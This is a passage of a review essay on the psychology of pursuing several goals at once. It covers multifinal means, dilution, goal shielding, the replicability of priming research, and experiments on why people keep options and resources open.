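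Schumpe and colleagues tried to rule out this kind of inference in their last tattoo study. They asked 48 other people to rate whether the harm to one goal helped or hindered the other, and the result did not change when they adjusted for those ratings. This is useful evidence, but outsiders may miss connections that matter to the person with the tattoo. One participant in the first study had gotten a tattoo to rebel against their parents, and the parents' disapproval may be what makes that tattoo effective.

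A lower rating is a mistake if serving the second goal takes nothing away from the first. The same run strengthens bones and protects the heart, so learning about the benefit to bones should not change a person's opinion of the benefit to the heart. A study group also serves two goals, preparing for an exam and seeing friends, but time spent talking about the weekend is not spent studying, so a lower rating for exam preparation can be accurate.

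Dilution can lead the commuter to make the wrong choice. Suppose cycling is as reliable as the bus, with an expected success of 0.9 for both goals, but dilution makes it seem like 0.7. If fitness is worth only 2, cycling will seem to be worth 7 + 1.4 = 8.4, and the commuter will take the bus for 9. In fact cycling is worth 9 + 1.8 = 10.8. But if cycling does have an expected success of only 0.7, perhaps because of hills and punctures, the bus is the right choice. An artificial agent that estimated those chances correctly would also choose the bus, so a preference for specialized means is not enough to show that an agent is subject to dilution.

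## How commitment to one goal suppresses the others

Dilution and the narrowing of means both require a person to have more than one goal in mind. When people are strongly committed to the goal they are pursuing, competing goals can become harder to think of, an effect psychologists call goal shielding. *Internal security vs. external options*, a study of misconduct that benefits an employer, describes the process as largely automatic. A student absorbed in an exam, for example, doesn't have to decide to forget about tonight's party. People can't rule out a means for conflicting with a goal they aren't thinking about.

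### Measuring suppression in milliseconds

People can't easily report on goals they have stopped thinking about, so researchers measure shielding indirectly, with a lexical decision task. A string of letters appears on a screen, and the participant presses one key if it is a word and another if it isn't. Just before the string, the researchers show either a word related to the focal goal or a neutral word. If participants recognize words about a competing goal more slowly after the focal-goal word than after the neutral one, the researchers infer that the focal goal has suppressed its competitor. The 20-millisecond slowing for words about alcohol in Köpetz's health study was a result of this kind.

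Veling and van Knippenberg (2006), in *Shielding Intentions from Distraction*, found a similar slowing for an intention that participants had formed only minutes earlier. Students memorized the names of six fruits and six animals. They then did a lexical decision task in which they also had to press the space bar after three of the fruit names, such as "peach", "melon" and "mango". On average, they took 698 milliseconds to recognize the other three fruits and 668 to recognize the animals. Students who slowed more on those fruits also tended to press the space bar faster, which suggests that suppressing the distracting fruits helped them carry out the instruction.

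The result is evidence about where shielding comes from. According to Veling and van Knippenberg, earlier researchers had argued that people learn it by repeatedly setting one goal aside for another, until they do so whenever the second goal comes to mind. But hardly anyone has practiced suppressing grapes in favor of peaches, so Veling and van Knippenberg proposed a more flexible mechanism that suppresses whatever might interfere. A more mundane explanation for their result is that "grape" made students hesitate over whether it was one of the three words on their list.

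Slow recognition could have more than one cause. *Inhibition in goal systems* (2008) proposes an account based on retrieval-induced forgetting, a memory effect in which recalling one item makes related items harder to recall. If that is right, repeatedly thinking of a goal might suppress related goals even in someone who isn't especially committed to it. Werner, Inzlicht and Ford argue in *Whither Inhibition?* (2022) that psychologists still don't agree on what inhibition is after a century of debate, and that researchers should treat it as an outcome people try to achieve rather than as a process that explains their success. The reaction times are still evidence that a competing goal has become less accessible, but they are weaker evidence that a dedicated mechanism protects the focal goal.

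### What makes shielding stronger or weaker

*Forgetting all else* (Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski, 2002) provides the main evidence on ordinary personal goals. Across six studies, bringing to mind a goal that people were committed to made alternative goals less accessible. The strength of the effect depended on how committed people were to the focal goal, how anxious or depressed they were, how much they needed cognitive closure and how tenaciously they pursued goals.

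In *Interpersonal Protection*, a dissertation supervised by Shah, Roman (2018) reports that more shielding is associated with stronger commitment and a higher need for closure. Roman also reports that duties and obligations produce more shielding than hopes and ideals. Anxiety encourages people to suppress alternatives when they are pursuing obligations, while depression may do so when they are pursuing ideals. Obligations also seem to be harder to suppress. *Internal security vs. external options* notes that goals people see as necessities tend to draw immediate attention, even when people are focused on another goal.

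Shielding also depends on how the goals are related. Shah and colleagues found that people suppressed an alternative goal more strongly when it served the same overarching purpose as the focal goal. Someone who has committed to running to get fit, for example, should be especially likely to stop thinking about swimming, since swimming could replace running. People suppressed an alternative less when it helped with the focal goal. A student determined to pass an exam may forget about a party but still think about getting enough sleep.

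Commitment to a goal mostly suppresses its rivals and substitutes, and it leaves more room for goals that support it. This makes sense if the function of shielding is to protect the focal goal. As Roman describes the findings of Shah and colleagues, people who shielded a goal effectively persisted longer at it and performed better.

Thinking of other people can trigger the same process. In a later study by Shah that Roman describes, reading the name of a parent or close friend brought to mind the goals that participants associated with that person. They then recalled fewer alternative goals and often felt more committed to the goal they associated with that person. Small reminders can therefore apparently raise a person's commitment to a goal for a while.

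### Hungry dieters before lunch

Köpetz's third experiment tested how shielding affects the choice of means. The focal goal was eating, and the background goal was keeping to a healthy diet. Köpetz kept the 43 of 61 psychology students who hadn't yet had lunch and who scored above the midpoint on questions about watching their weight and expecting to eat healthily.

The students came in during lunch hours, supposedly for a study of how people's tastes in food vary over the day. They began with a lexical decision task, which was included only to remind one group of food. For that group, 18 of the 24 strings were words about eating, such as "buffet" and "appetite". The other group saw neutral words, such as "chair", in their place. Köpetz expected the food words to make students hungrier and so more committed to eating. At the end of the session, the students who had seen food words rated their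 hunger at 5.96 out of 10, and the others rated theirs at 5.36.

After the reminder, the students picked all the foods they wanted to eat at that moment from a list of 20. Half the foods on the list were healthy, such as salad and strawberries, and half were unhealthy, such as pizza and fries. Two raters had judged the two kinds about equally tasty.

| Words seen beforehand | Healthy foods chosen | Unhealthy foods chosen | All foods chosen |
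|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.54 | 1.79 | 5.33 |
| About eating | 3.73 | 3.68 | 7.42 |

The food words increased the number of foods students wanted by about two, and nearly all of the increase came from unhealthy foods, which doubled. Healthy foods are multifinal for a dieter because they satisfy hunger and fit the diet. Students with a stronger commitment to eating wanted as many healthy foods as the others did but were less selective about the rest, so healthy foods made up half of what they wanted instead of two thirds. Köpetz calls the unhealthy foods unifinal because they served only the goal of eating. For a dieter, though, a burger is closer to a counterfinal means, because it undermines the goal these students had stated minutes earlier.

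Köpetz concludes that commitment restores the set of means to the size it would have without the background goal. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment had no group of students who were just as hungry but didn't care about dieting. The hungrier students chose equal numbers of two equally tasty kinds of food, as one would expect if they had stopped thinking about their diet.

The students might instead have remembered the diet and simply wanted food more. Suppose satisfying hunger is worth 4 to a dieter, and the damage a pizza does to the diet counts as 5. The pizza is then worth 4 – 5 = –1, and the dieter leaves it. If hunger raises the value of eating to 7, the pizza is worth 7 – 5 = 2, and the dieter eats it. But if eating stays at 4 and the dieter half forgets the diet, so that the damage counts as only 2, the pizza is also worth 4 – 2 = 2. The salad doesn't damage the diet,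 so it is worth choosing in every case. Students who weighed hunger against the diet in this way, without any shielding, would therefore produce the same table.

Reaction times favor shielding over this simpler account. After choosing their foods, the students did another lexical decision task, in which a word related to eating or a neutral word flashed for 50 milliseconds before each word about dieting, such as "thin" or "waistline".

 

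Köpetz reports that students in the hungrier group took 628 milliseconds to recognize such words after a flashed food word and 569 after a neutral one. The other group showed no reliable difference, with 554 milliseconds after food words and 594 after neutral ones. The hungrier group's slowing of 59 milliseconds is about three times that in the health study, and an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits gives no reason to expect it.

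Köpetz then tested whether this suppression explained the larger appetite. Students who were slower to recognize diet words had chosen more foods. Controlling for reaction time reduced the standardized effect of the food words on the number of foods chosen from 0.34 to 0.17, which was no longer significant. A Sobel test, which checks whether such an indirect path differs from zero, gave Z = 1.91, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. A bigger problem is that the students chose their foods before the reaction-time test. Picking fries and a burger may itself lead a dieter to put the diet out of mind, so the analysis can't establish whether suppression led to the choices or followed from them.

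A reminder of food can also activate the goal of dieting rather than suppress it. *Sweet lies*, a study of food choice in weight-concerned women, used nearly the same task to measure how strongly temptations bring the diet to mind. Earlier research had linked this association with successful self-control. Roman describes related findings as counteractive self-control. Dieters judge junk food more harshly after a reminder of their diet, and students with an active achievement goal value recreational activities less. People who are already good at self-control are more likely to react this way, and the reaction weakens as the threatened goal matters less to them. Whether hunger suppresses the goal of dieting or activates it therefore probably depends on the dieter.

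### When every option breaks the diet

The students in Köpetz's study could always pick a salad. In *You Don't Blow Your Diet on Twinkies*, Goldsmith, Friedman and Dhar (2019) asked what people do when every option conflicts with their goal. For example, someone trying to lose weight might have to choose between chocolate cake and a scoop of ice cream. One might expect them to choose the ice cream because it would harm the diet less.

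In six experiments, the researchers reminded participants of a background goal, for instance by having them look at covers of health magazines and write about one of them. Participants then chose between two options that both conflicted with that goal. One option served the focal goal, usually indulgence, better than the other. The comparison groups got no reminder, except in the fifth experiment, when they were reminded of a goal that didn't conflict with the options.

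| Background goal | Option that best served the focal goal | Chosen after a reminder of the background goal | Chosen by the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving money | Resort stay for $944 instead of $524 | 68% | 46% |
| Health | Chocolate-frosted doughnut instead of glazed | 73% | 46% |
| Indulgence | Healthier spinach instead of tastier | 48% | 38% |
| Health | Chocolate bar with 485 calories instead of 415 | 57% | 22% |
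| Health | Box of chocolates for $66.78 instead of $58.01 | 69% | 38% |
| Protecting the environment | Luxury SUV for $199 a day instead of $129 | 47% | 26% |
| Health | Chocolate bar for $4.99 instead of $2.99 | 37% | 24% |

Every time, the reminder made people more likely to choose the option that best served the focal goal, even when that option did the most harm to the background goal. The pattern reversed when Goldsmith and colleagues offered bars with 115 and 185 calories, neither of which seemed to conflict with health. Only 28 percent of those with a health reminder chose the higher-calorie bar, compared with 48 percent of those without one, though this difference was not statistically significant.

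Simple addition can't explain the main result, because a stronger wish to save money should make the cheaper resort more attractive. Ordinary shielding doesn't explain it well either, because forgetting about savings would only return people to the choices they'd have made without the reminder. To push them past that point, the choice would have to suppress the savings goal below its normal level. Goldsmith and colleagues tested for suppression separately, using a lexical decision task. After looking at the two high-calorie bars, people with a health reminder still had health more in mind than the comparison group did.

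The researchers' explanation is that conflict makes people want a justification. If they are going to break their diet anyway, the best excuse is that the dessert was worth it. In the last experiment, some participants had to write down their reasons before choosing. Among those without a health reminder, this raised the share choosing the expensive bar from 24 to 37 percent, the same share as the reminder produced alone. Among those with the reminder, writing down reasons made little difference (35 percent chose the expensive bar), perhaps because they were already looking for an excuse. This pattern was only marginally significant.

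There is some independent reason to doubt that goal conflict sends people looking for justifications. In *Data Replicada #10*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, Joe and Leif (2021) repeated a study from a different article, which had claimed that goal conflict leads people to spend more time on work and less on leisure because work is easier to justify. They ran it twice, each time with more than 1,000 people, about five times the original sample. The effect on work was slightly negative once and slightly positive once. The effect on leisure was in the predicted direction both times, but it was less than half its original size and not significant. The original researchers pointed out that the second replication did find a significant difference between the two effects, and that the pandemic may have changed how people thought about work and leisure. The replications didn't test the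 choices between desserts and resorts, but they weaken the general idea behind them.

None of the six experiments offered an explicit option to choose nothing. In the doughnut experiment, participants were free to leave without one of the real doughnuts, but all of them took one. Goldsmith and colleagues didn't check whether anybody ate theirs. The results therefore provide little evidence about what dieters do when they can refuse dessert rather than having to choose one.

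### Two goals in balance, or one in command

People with several active goals favor multifinal means, but strong commitment to one goal lifts the limits that the others impose. The commuter from the previous section, who valued punctuality at 10 and fitness at 4, shows how both can be true. When both goals were active, the commuter narrowly preferred cycling to the bus.

Punctuality may become more important to the commuter, for example after a warning from the boss. The bus has an expected success of 0.9 against 0.7 for cycling, so each point of value added to punctuality favors the bus by 0.2. Fitness adds a constant 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 to cycling, so the bus becomes the better choice once punctuality is worth more than 2.8 / 0.2 = 14. Shielding lowers this threshold. If the warning also makes the commuter think less about fitness, so that its value drops to 2, fitness adds only 1.4 to cycling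 and the threshold falls to 7. The commuter would then choose the bus even with punctuality at its original value of 10.

But commitment to a goal doesn't lead people to reject a means simply because it is multifinal. If cycling were also the most reliable way to get to work, the commuter would cycle at any level of commitment. Köpetz similarly suggests that stronger commitment should no longer weaken people's preference for a multifinal means when it is also the most effective one for the focal goal. The healthy foods in the lunch experiment stayed on the hungry students' lists for much the same reason, since they also satisfy hunger.

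Commitment to one goal removes a reason for restraint by suppressing the others. Köpetz gives the example of a hungry diabetic, for whom forgetting the diet could have grave consequences. Köpetz also suggests that after a terrorist attack, people may become so committed to security that they lose sight of civil liberties and the humane treatment of others, and accept policies they would otherwise reject. *Suicide Prevention Measures at High-Risk Locations* raises a similar concern about people in acute distress, in whom commitment to a harmful goal may shut out thoughts of seeking help or of the effect on others. These examples are extrapolations from experiments that measured reaction times and everyday choices such as lunch, and Köpetz presented the terrorism example as a subject for future research.

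It is also unclear how people behave when they are strongly committed to two goals at once, such as a career and a family. Köpetz suspected that they would spend more time looking for means that serve both, and be better at finding them. But if focusing on one goal suppresses the other, they might instead alternate, ignoring their family while working late and then their job while taking a week off.

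## How far the human findings can be trusted

Experiments on multiple goals only work if participants have a second goal in mind, and researchers often supplied one through priming, a brief or disguised reminder. In Köpetz's health study, for example, flashing the word "exam" was supposed to make doing well in school an active goal. If the flash did nothing, all the participants had the same single goal, and the differences between the groups are not evidence of how people handle two. Since 2012, researchers have published many failed attempts to reproduce well-known priming effects. Our trust in a finding about multifinal means should therefore depend partly on how the experimenters brought the goals to mind.

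### From recognizing a word to acting on it

In semantic priming, a word makes related words easier to recognize. People who have just seen "nurse" identify "doctor" faster than people who have just seen "cat". Social priming is the more ambitious claim that such cues also change what people think, feel or do. In the most famous social priming experiment, students who had worked with words about old age supposedly walked more slowly afterward.

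*Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) reviews 70 close replications, or attempts to repeat an experiment as exactly as possible, of 49 social priming findings. The replications had 30,372 participants, about ten times as many as the original studies. The paper compares results using Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals within a group vary. If the standard deviation for the number of foods students choose is two, a d of 0.40 means that a reminder changes the average by 0.8 foods, and a d of 0.002 means a change of 0.004 foods.

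The review's main result is the difference between replications that involved at least one of the original authors and those by independent teams. The 18 with an original author had an average d of 0.40, and 12 were significant. The 52 by independent teams had an average d of 0.002 (95 percent confidence interval –0.03 to 0.03), and none found a significant effect in the original direction.

Bad luck can't explain the 52 failed replications. If the true effect were 0.40, a study with 63 participants, the average for the original experiments, would find a significant effect about one time in three. Even if the independent replications had been only that size, the chance of 52 failures in a row would be less than one in a billion, and most of the replications were larger.

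Replication Index's *Gary Latham* (2026), a post on a blog about the credibility of psychological research, describes a similar split in studies of employees. In the best-known studies, a picture of a runner winning a race was supposed to activate the goal of achievement and improve performance at work. Studies by the management researcher Gary Latham and close collaborators succeeded 78 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for other laboratories. Latham credited pilot studies for the higher rate. But in four later experiments by Latham and a colleague, the pooled effect of a picture without feedback on performance was only 0.13, and its confidence interval included zero.

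### When the reminder is a goal

Replications of goal priming have also gone badly, though it may seem more plausible than the claim that words about old age slow people down, since a goal gives people a reason to act. Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013), in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, repeated an influential experiment in which words about achievement had improved performance on a later task. With 98 participants they found no effect, and the averages differed in the opposite direction from the original result. The original researchers had reported a stronger effect after a five-minute delay, so Harris and colleagues added one and tested another 66 people, again finding no effect.

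A larger test bears more directly on the multifinality experiments. In 2008, Albarracín and others reported that people primed with a goal of action responded more in a later task than people primed with a goal of inaction, provided they hadn't already satisfied the goal. The lunch study and the fourth experiment by Chun and colleagues rely on the same idea, that a goal stops influencing behavior once a person has fulfilled it. In *Many Labs 5*, Corker and colleagues (2020) repeated the action-goal experiment with 1,690 participants at seven American colleges and universities, compared with 98 participants in the original. Some participants did the original word-completion task and others unscrambled sentences, in case the original task was a poor way to activate a goal. Neither version reproduced the original pattern.

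Three replications of the action-goal study failed and one had mixed results, according to the *Increasing and decreasing motor and cognitive output* page of an online replication atlas kept by FORRT, an organization that promotes open and reproducible research. In the mixed one, a combined analysis found a significant effect under the revised procedure but not under the original.

### What defenders of priming reply

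The main evidence on the other side is a much larger body of published studies. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis that combined 862 effects from 351 studies, found an average d of 0.37. This changed little after adjusting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes and omit failures. The paper also describes an earlier meta-analysis in which priming worked better when people valued the primed behavior and had no chance to satisfy the goal. We would expect this pattern if priming activates a goal, and a mere association between words would not obviously produce it.

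But averaging biased studies doesn't remove their bias. Mac Giolla and colleagues point out that statistical corrections depend on unknowns, such as how often researchers left out results that didn't fit. Dai and colleagues summarize an earlier meta-analysis in which reminders of money had significant effects in published and unpublished reports but not in preregistered ones, where researchers had committed to their analysis in advance. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) adds that even if the true effect were 0.30 or 0.40, the classic studies would have been too small to detect it reliably. It also asks why priming's strongest defenders don't demonstrate the effect in new preregistered experiments.

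Baumeister, Bushman and Tice (2023), in *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology*, instead question the replications. They concede that priming's record in projects run across several laboratories is "dismal", with more than a dozen attempts and essentially no successes. But other kinds of social psychology also did poorly: of 36 multi-site projects, 27 failed completely and only four clearly succeeded. Baumeister and colleagues suspect that replicators have less incentive than original researchers to keep participants engaged. Many projects had to discard 20 to 40 percent of their data, and in some the manipulation visibly failed. If participants in the "sad" group are no sadder than the others, for example, the experiment hasn't tested whether sadness has an effect.

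The point about failed manipulations is valid for any replication in which the reminder never activated the goal, but it is less convincing as a defense of the theory. Köpetz's account concerns background goals that shape choices in food courts and shops, where nobody makes sure that people pay attention. If activating a goal takes a skilled experimenter and a carefully prepared participant, such influences should be rarer in daily life than the theory implies. Other defenders argue that priming depends on context. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that some unknown condition would then have to have canceled the effect in all 52 independent replications.

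Mac Giolla and colleagues acknowledge that the replicated findings weren't a random sample. Skeptics may have picked the ones that looked weakest, so the review doesn't establish the failure rate for priming studies in general. Still, it is a good reason to ask for a successful independent replication of a priming finding.

### The four main papers

No independent team appears to have published a direct replication, successful or failed, of any of the four main papers: *Forgetting all else* on shielding, *The Dilution Model*, *The multifinality constraints effect* and *Multifinality in Implicit Choice*. All four appeared in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, and FORRT's listing for that journal doesn't include them. FORRT warns that a missing record means only that its atlas hasn't indexed a replication attempt.

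Kruglanski is an author of all four. That is normal for a theory's founder, but in the priming review, having an original author involved was by far the best predictor of a successful replication. New experiments by the same group therefore add less assurance than the same number of independent experiments would.

Some neighboring findings about goals have been replicated. Ballard and others reported in 2016 that people pursuing several goals at once depart from the best strategy, and that they do so differently when trying to achieve things than when trying to avoid them. FORRT's *Departures from optimality when pursuing multiple approach or avoidance goals* page reports that a 2019 replication found the same interaction, with a standardized effect of –0.46 and a p-value below 0.001. FORRT's *Goals as Reference Points* page records a successful 2024 replication, in which people were more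 willing to exert effort for a close goal than for a distant one. But FORRT's *Dynamics of self-regulation* page lists a failed replication of another study of explicit goals, on how progress toward a goal affects motivation.

The successes show that how people handle several goals can be studied reproducibly when the goals are in plain view. Ballard asked which goal people prioritize, not which means they find acceptable, so the successes don't confirm anything about multifinal means.

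### How much each experiment depends on priming

The health study is the most open to doubt. It used only hidden words to activate a background goal, then measured which activities people chose. Its result therefore requires hidden words to influence choices, an effect that independent teams have failed to reproduce. The curvilinear relation between shared means and narrowing depends on this experiment.

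Experiments on shielding also flashed words, but most measured how quickly people recognized other words. Mac Giolla and colleagues left such studies out of their review because semantic priming was not in dispute. A meta-analysis that Dai and colleagues summarize found that hidden words affected the processing of related ones with an average d of 0.80. So the measuring technique is sound in principle. But shielding requires a goal word to slow recognition of a competing goal, whereas ordinary semantic priming speeds recognition up. The reliability of semantic priming therefore doesn't establish that shielding occurs.

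Goschke and Dreisbach, in *Conflict-Triggered Goal Shielding*, studied shielding without priming a goal. They gave people a task in which some trials called for two conflicting responses, and also asked them to watch for cues to do something else. People monitored less for those cues after a conflict. This supports the general idea that the mind can protect a current task from distraction, but it concerns brief changes in attention, not commitment to something like a career.

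In the fabric, cola and dessert experiments, participants could see the reminder but had no reason to connect it with the choice that followed. These experiments share an assumption with the failed ones, that a seemingly unrelated cue carries over into a later decision. The reminder's visibility isn't enough to make their results reliable, because the sentence-unscrambling task in the action-goal replication was also in plain view.

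The lunch study is easier to trust because its effect could occur without any unconscious influence. Participants wrote down their real plans for that afternoon, and remembering a class at one o'clock is an ordinary reason to want food quickly. But open tasks don't guarantee a reliable result. The goal-conflict finding that failed in two large replications had also used writing tasks. Data Colada estimated that if goal conflict affected leisure as little as the replications suggested, the original study had only a 10 to 12 percent chance of detecting the effect.

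The evidence for dilution depends least on priming. In the exercise and library experiments, participants read or wrote about the means itself before rating it, so the results did not rely on a cue from an unrelated task.

### Small samples, narrow margins and few examples

The lunch study avoided priming but was too small. It had only 19 men in each group, so a difference had to reach a d of about 0.66 to be significant. If the true effect were 0.37, the average that defenders of priming report, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in five, and any significant result would greatly exaggerate the effect. A study would need about 230 students to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

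Results just inside the 5 percent threshold deserve particular suspicion when samples are this small. Mac Giolla and colleagues recalculated the p-values of the original priming studies, all of which had been presented as significant, and found that several lay between 0.052 and 0.079. A series of small studies should normally produce both clear successes and clear failures. When nearly all the results fall close to the threshold, researchers may have chosen, perhaps unintentionally, the analyses that put them there. The slowing for words about alcohol in the health study only just reached the threshold, and the test of whether suppression explained the hungry dieters' choices narrowly missed it. Two such results prove nothing about how anyone analyzed the data, but they could easily disappear in a replication.

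Some of these studies used too few examples, a problem that more participants wouldn't fix. The health study used only one background goal for each level of overlap, so even with a thousand students, it couldn't have shown that the number of shared means explained why school and beer had different effects. Köpetz would have needed several goals at each level to show that. The research on counterfinal means has the same problem with mouthwash and tattoos, as does the research on dilution with exercise. The failure to find dilution in romantic relationships shows that the choice of example can matter.

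### Which findings can bear weight

From strongest to weakest, the findings rank roughly as follows:

1. People tend to prefer a means that serves several goals they know they have, as long as it costs them little on the main one. Studies of phones and medicines that described the options openly point this way, and so does simple addition of benefits. This can bear weight, although it isn't distinctively human.
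2. Learning that a means serves another goal can make it look less effective for the first. Several kinds of experiment support dilution without relying on hidden words. It is reasonable to expect it for some unfamiliar means, but not as a general law.
3. Commitment to a goal makes its competitors harder to think of. Six studies and some related work by other laboratories support this as a claim about attention and memory. The further claim that it changes which means people choose rests largely on 43 dieters.
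4. When every option harms a background goal, a reminder of that goal pushes people toward the option that best serves the focal one. The direction was the same in six experiments by researchers outside Kruglanski's group. But the reminders were of the visible, seemingly unrelated kind, and the proposed explanation is in doubt.
5. Adding an active goal narrows the set of acceptable means. The lunch study makes this plausible, but it was tiny. The multifinality constraints effect is a hypothesis worth testing, and a prediction shouldn't depend on it alone.
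6. A means seems more effective because it harms another goal. This effect was weak or absent in several of the studies designed to find it.
7. Background goals steer choices without people noticing, and the narrowing is greatest when goals share only some of their means. Both claims depend on the kind of priming that independent teams have failed to reproduce, so neither should bear any weight until such a team succeeds.

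## Do people favor money, open options and power for their breadth?

The foods and activities in the experiments on multifinal means served goals that participants already had. Money does this too, but much of its value comes from serving goals its owner doesn't have yet. Someone with $5,000 in savings may later spend it on a bicycle, dental work or a flight to a funeral, none of which they have in mind today.

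The commuter could have at least three motives for keeping the $5,000. The money may serve several goals the commuter already has, such as repairing the roof and visiting a sister. It may be a reserve for goals the commuter can't foresee. Or the commuter may value the balance itself and enjoy seeing it grow. Someone who sees only the bank statement can't tell these motives apart, but they lead to different behavior when circumstances change.

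### What an unused option is worth

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, gave the insurance motive a precise form. The theorem concerns menus, which are sets of options from which a person will later take one. A person has a preference for flexibility if they consider a menu at least as good as any menu that leaves out some of its items. On the usual view of rational choice, a menu is as good as its best item, so adding a second-best item changes nothing. Kreps allowed two menus combined to be strictly better than either one alone, even though the person will still take only one item.

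This makes sense if people don't know what they will want when the time comes. In words, the formula that Sadowski gives for Kreps's theorem is:

value of a menu = sum over possible future tastes of (probability of the taste × value of the best item on the menu for someone with that taste)

Suppose a traveler packing for a weekend can take a novel, running shoes or both, and is equally likely to arrive tired or energetic. The novel is worth 8 to a tired traveler and 2 to an energetic one, and the shoes are worth 1 and 10. The novel alone is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, and the shoes alone are worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5. Packing both is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, although the traveler will use only one of them. Adding the novel to the shoes increases the value by 3.5, so it is worth packing if the burden of carrying it is less than 3.5.

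If the traveler were 90 percent sure of feeling energetic, the shoes alone would be worth 9.1 and both items 9.8, so the novel would add only 0.7. If the traveler were certain, the novel would add nothing, because the value of flexibility comes entirely from uncertainty.

This works even if neither item serves more than one goal. The novel, for example, does nothing for the traveler's fitness. Money is broader than either item because its holder can choose among everything it can buy. Someone unsure of their future goals therefore has a reason to hold money rather than things, even if they have only one goal at a time.

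People sometimes prefer fewer options, though. A dieter who expects to be tempted may pick a restaurant that doesn't serve dessert. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended the theory to cover this kind of commitment.

### Tests that separate the motives

The table shows how a person's demand for a resource should change in four situations, depending on the motive.

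| Change in the situation | Serving several present goals | Insuring against unknown goals | Valuing the resource itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person achieves one of the present goals in another way | Wants less | Little change | Little change |
| The person finds out exactly what they will want later | Little change | Wants only what those goals require | Little change |
| The person can get more for free at any later time | Still wants some now | No reason to store any | Still wants it |
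| The resource stops being usable for anything else | Wants none | Wants none | Still wants it |

In their fourth experiment, Chun and colleagues ran a test of the kind in the first row. People lost their preference for the multifinal option once they had satisfied the background goal in another way.

People's later choices can also provide evidence about why they keep options open. Ahn and Sarver (2013) developed a theory that connects the menus people prefer with what they then choose, and worked out when the two match. A traveler who packs running gear and a novel every weekend but always goes running either misjudges their own tastes or has another reason for bringing the novel. A single weekend wouldn't show this, because an option can be worth having even if it goes unused.

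### A candy bar with one use or several

Researchers can test whether people value breadth by giving them the same object with different numbers of permitted uses. In the first experiment in *How the environment evokes actions that lead to different goals*, 51 students chose a type of candy bar and worked to earn two of them. They had to eat one bar right after the experiment but could take the other home and do whatever they liked with it. On a five-point scale, their average liking was 3.94 for the take-home bar and 3.29 for the other. They were also willing to work harder for the take-home bar.

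The students may have preferred eating candy at home, so a second, preregistered experiment dropped any mention of home. The researchers told participants they were "forced" to eat one bar but "free" to eat the other, give it away or sell it back. The 58 people in the analysis liked the free bar more (6.62 out of 9, compared with 5.12), although they were about equally keen to take either home. Of the 60 people who took part, 34 sold the free bar back for 50 euro cents.

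The researchers also tested whether the flexible bar influenced action more than the restricted bar. Participants had learned to press a different key for each bar and to associate each bar with a shape. In the final task, a shape appeared just before a signal to press one of the keys. The flexible bar's shape sped up presses of the flexible bar's key, while the restricted bar's shape did not clearly help its own key. This pattern was significant in both experiments (p = 0.018 and p = 0.016), so the second replicated the first, though the same team ran both.

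The results are only weak evidence that people favor breadth. The researchers acknowledge that forcing people to eat a bar may have spoiled it for them, in which case participants disliked being forced rather than valuing the extra uses. Everyone also had to eat one bar on the spot, and few people want two in a row, so it was sensible to prefer a second bar that they could sell. Since the experimenters had listed these uses, participants could make that choice without thinking about unknown future goals.

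### Paying to keep doors open

Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, measured what people will give up to keep an option available. Participants had a fixed number of clicks, usually 100, in a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. Each click inside a room paid a random amount of a few cents, while moving to another room used up a click and paid nothing. All three doors stayed open for some players. For others, any door they weren't using shrank with each click and vanished for good after 15 clicks unless they visited it in time.

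In the first experiment, with 157 participants, the average payoff was 3 cents in every room, so the best strategy was to pick one and stay there. Players with permanent doors switched rooms 7.47 times on average, and players with shrinking doors switched 16.70 times. Switching cost the two groups 8 and 14 percent of their possible earnings, respectively.

Players in that experiment had to discover the payoffs themselves, so some of the switching may have been sensible exploration. In the second experiment, Shin and Ariely told some players that all the rooms had the same average payoff and let others practice first. Both groups switched somewhat less than players without this information, but the threat of losing a door had about the same effect as before. In rare cases, players visited another room for a single click and went straight back, which used three clicks and taught them very little.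 They did this more often when doors could vanish.

A third experiment charged some players an extra 3 cents for each switch, and the effect of shrinking doors persisted. The fee raised the cost of switching by only about 30 percent, because each switch already used up a click worth 10 cents on average, according to Shin and Ariely's list of payoffs. They describe the fee as doubling the cost.

The fourth experiment is the most informative about motives. Some of the 91 players could restore a vanished door at any time for 0, 6 or 30 cents. When restoring a door is free, letting it vanish doesn't reduce a player's future options, so someone who wants only flexibility should treat it like a permanent door. Players with permanent doors switched 6.06 times on average, compared with 10.38 times for players who could restore doors for free and 12.76 times for those whose doors vanished for good.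 Raising the price from 0 to 30 cents had no significant effect on switching.

Shin and Ariely conclude that people were mainly trying to avoid the unpleasantness of watching an option disappear. This differs from all three motives for holding money. A person who dislikes losing options will work to keep the ones they have, but this dislike gives them no reason to acquire new ones. Results were similar whether restoring an option was free or impossible, but the groups had only around 20 people each, so this similarity doesn't rule out some role for flexibility.

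Other laboratories have reproduced the basic effect. Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, had 63 students in Göttingen play a version set in casinos. When players expected payoffs to stay stable, they switched 5.5 times if the rooms were always available and 8.9 times if rooms could close. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, had earlier observed the same effect. According to Neth and colleagues, people in that study were more willing to abandon inferior options when the options were easier to tell apart. The Göttingen experiment did not let players reopen closed rooms for free, so it supports the finding that people try to keep options open but not the explanation that they do so out of an aversion to loss.

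Neth and colleagues also suggest that the behavior may be more sensible than it looks. They told students, falsely, that one casino's machines paid less the longer someone played them and that another's paid more. Students switched most when they expected payoffs to fall, and the threat of closure had its largest effect in that case. Someone who has to move on soon has good reason to keep alternatives available. In the game itself, though, players in rooms that could close switched more but earned no more per play than the others.

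All these players had the same goal throughout, which was to win money or points. The experiments varied what players knew about the rooms and what they expected to happen to them, but never how sure players were of what they would want later. These experiments therefore leave the insurance motive in Kreps's sense largely untested.

### Earning more than one can use

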